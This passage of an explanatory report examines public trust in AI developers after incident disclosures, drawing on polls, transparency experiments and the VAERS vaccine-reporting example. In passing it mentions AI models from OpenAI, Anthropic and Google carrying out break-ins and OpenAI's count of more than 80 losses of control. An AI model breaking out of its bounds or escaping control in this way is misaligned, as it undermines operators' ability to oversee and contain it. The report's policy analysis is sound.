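| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March and 16 June–19 July 2026 | Share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65%, then 68% |
| Rutgers | Late 2024 and 5 July–1 August 2026 | Confidence in AI to act in the public interest | 46% both times |
| Reuters/Ipsos | August and September 2026 | Share who think AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, then 39% |

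The Annenberg survey has the best design because the same 1,241 people answered both rounds. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, so it can serve as a baseline for a later survey but cannot show the announcement's effect. The three-point rise between rounds was also too small to rule out chance.

The Rutgers researchers were interviewing people when the news broke, so anyone with the interview dates could compare people who answered before 21 July with people who answered after it, although the two groups might differ in other ways. Average confidence was unchanged, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A security breach is unlikely to have moved the two parties in opposite directions, so party politics probably explains more of the change than anything AI companies published.

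The first of the two Reuters/Ipsos polls came after the July disclosures, so the rise to 39% could at most reflect the later ones. The rise is also small enough to be due to chance. With about 1,300 people in each poll, chance is a plausible explanation unless the two results differ by almost four points.

None of the three series measured how far people trust AI companies. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) describes a daily tracker of whether people trust individual AI brands "to do the right thing", with answers from "a lot" to "not at all". The tracker could show whether trust in OpenAI fell relative to trust in its rivals after 21 July, much as the mining study compared two groups of mines. The comparison would work only briefly, because Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models before the end of the month.

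Even perfect polling would combine people's reactions to the break-in with their reactions to OpenAI's openness about it. To separate them, researchers would need to compare people who heard about the same failure in different ways.

### Experiments on disclosure

An experiment can test whether openness earns trust by giving some people a frank account of a problem and others a vague one. The best-known example is *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, and others read specific information about its good or bad features.

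People given specific bad news about the vaccine were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more than people given vague reassurance did. The vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and those who read it were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

An AI company that reports a failure frankly could likewise lose customers but gain credibility. Managers with sales targets will notice the lost customers first, which is an argument for making every company report. But the health authorities were not selling the vaccines, whereas an AI company is selling the product whose fault it admits, so readers may give it less credit for honesty.

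Another group of experiments seems to point the other way. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested what happens when people admit to using AI in their work. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann found that the admission lowered trust. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the effects:

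| Who admitted using AI | Whose trust fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly or people were told it was mandatory. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to legitimacy, meaning whether people think the work was done properly. For example, a student who expects a professor to read an essay may feel cheated on learning that software graded it.

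Disclosing AI use is different from reporting an incident. OpenAI's report on a failed test reveals that something went wrong and perhaps what the company did about it. It doesn't reveal that a machine did work people expected from a human, because people already know that OpenAI uses AI. The 16–20% losses are therefore a poor guide to what an AI developer would lose by reporting an incident.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed a person's use of AI than when the person admitted it, according to the University of Arizona. If the same is true of AI incidents, Google would have lost more trust by waiting until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about its models' break-ins than Anthropic lost by announcing its own. But a company that expects nobody to find out about an incident could still do best by staying silent.

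How a company discloses may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail news outlets should give readers about their use of AI, found that not every disclosure lowered trust. It also found a trade-off between readers' desire for more transparency and their trust in the articles.

A more direct test for AI incident reporting would show people reports from two developers, one careful and one careless, with a frank and a vague version of each report. Researchers could then ask people which developer they trusted and check whether it was the careful one. Unlike a poll of average trust, this would measure what O'Neill cares about, which is whether people trust those who deserve it.

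### When raw reports mislead

People who do read public reports can draw the wrong conclusion from them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US federal health agencies have run since 1990, is a well-known example. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it, and anyone can search the reports online. Jim Laidler, an American doctor, once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff later removed it with his permission.

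True reports mislead more people than invented ones. Suppose a million elderly people receive a vaccine, and 5% of people their age die in an ordinary year. That is 50,000 deaths a year, so about 960 people will die within a week of vaccination even if the vaccine does nothing. During the Covid-19 campaign, health workers had to report deaths after vaccination whatever the cause. Opponents of the vaccines then shared the totals as if the vaccines had caused every death.

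AI reports could cause the same confusion. Suppose 2% of patients on blood thinners have a serious bleed each year when doctors choose the dose alone. Among 100,000 patients, that is 2,000 bleeds. If hospitals use an AI dosing tool for these patients and it prevents a quarter of the bleeds, 1,500 patients will still bleed, and their families could file 1,500 accurate reports. A newspaper could then link the tool to 1,500 injuries when it had prevented 500. Only a comparison with similar patients treated without the tool would show the benefit.

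The agencies that run VAERS warn users that a report does not prove a vaccine caused anything, and people must confirm that they have read the warning before they search the data. This helps a careful reader, but the warning is lost when somebody copies a number into a social media post.

Following up on the reports works better. Officials treat an unusual cluster as a reason to investigate, and they can check it against the medical records of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In April 2021, the same kind of raw data that was misleading people online helped them find a real danger. Six reports of a rare type of blood clot led the agencies to pause use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and further investigation confirmed the risk.

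An AI incident database could reduce misreading by listing three facts beside each count: how many people used the system or how many hours it was tested, whether anyone confirmed that the AI caused the harm, and what the company changed. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, for example, lacks most of this context.

Publishing raw data does not satisfy determined sceptics. According to IPS Journal, many people who doubt vaccines believe that nobody discloses side effects honestly, even though VAERS is open to everyone. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% by 2024. IPS Journal attributes this decline less to new scientific evidence than to falling trust in institutions, sources of information and governance.

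### Trust at second hand

Few members of the public will read an AI report. Even people who work in AI often know little about the Hiroshima framework. In Verasight's June survey, 56% of respondents said they were not familiar enough with a safety dispute between the government and Anthropic to say whom they trusted to judge the company's model. Most people have to rely on others to read the reports and tell them whether to worry.

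Journalists reach the most people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But a break-in is more newsworthy than a well-run safety committee, so journalists cover incident reports more readily than practice reports, which further disadvantages companies that are candid.

Regulators could read the reports on the public's behalf. Airline passengers don't study maintenance records, because they expect an aviation authority to do it. SB 53 relies on a similar arrangement, since the public can't see the reports that developers file and has to trust officials to act on them.

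Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 and higher than the 59% who doubted the companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre, in which 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well. However, when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government and 15% chose AI companies.

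Independent review by outside evaluators is a possible alternative with 89% support, but that support is for the idea of an independent evaluator. Few people could say whether a particular evaluator is independent, and the argument over METR's ties to the companies it reviews shows that specialists disagree about this too.

Business customers already have reason to read incident reports closely, and insurers could add to the pressure on suppliers to publish them. For example, an insurer could charge a hospital more if the supplier of its dosing tool kept its incident records private. Patients would then benefit from the reports without reading them or having an opinion of the supplier. People who use a free chatbot at home have no purchasing department to read the reports for them, so they have to depend on journalists and officials.
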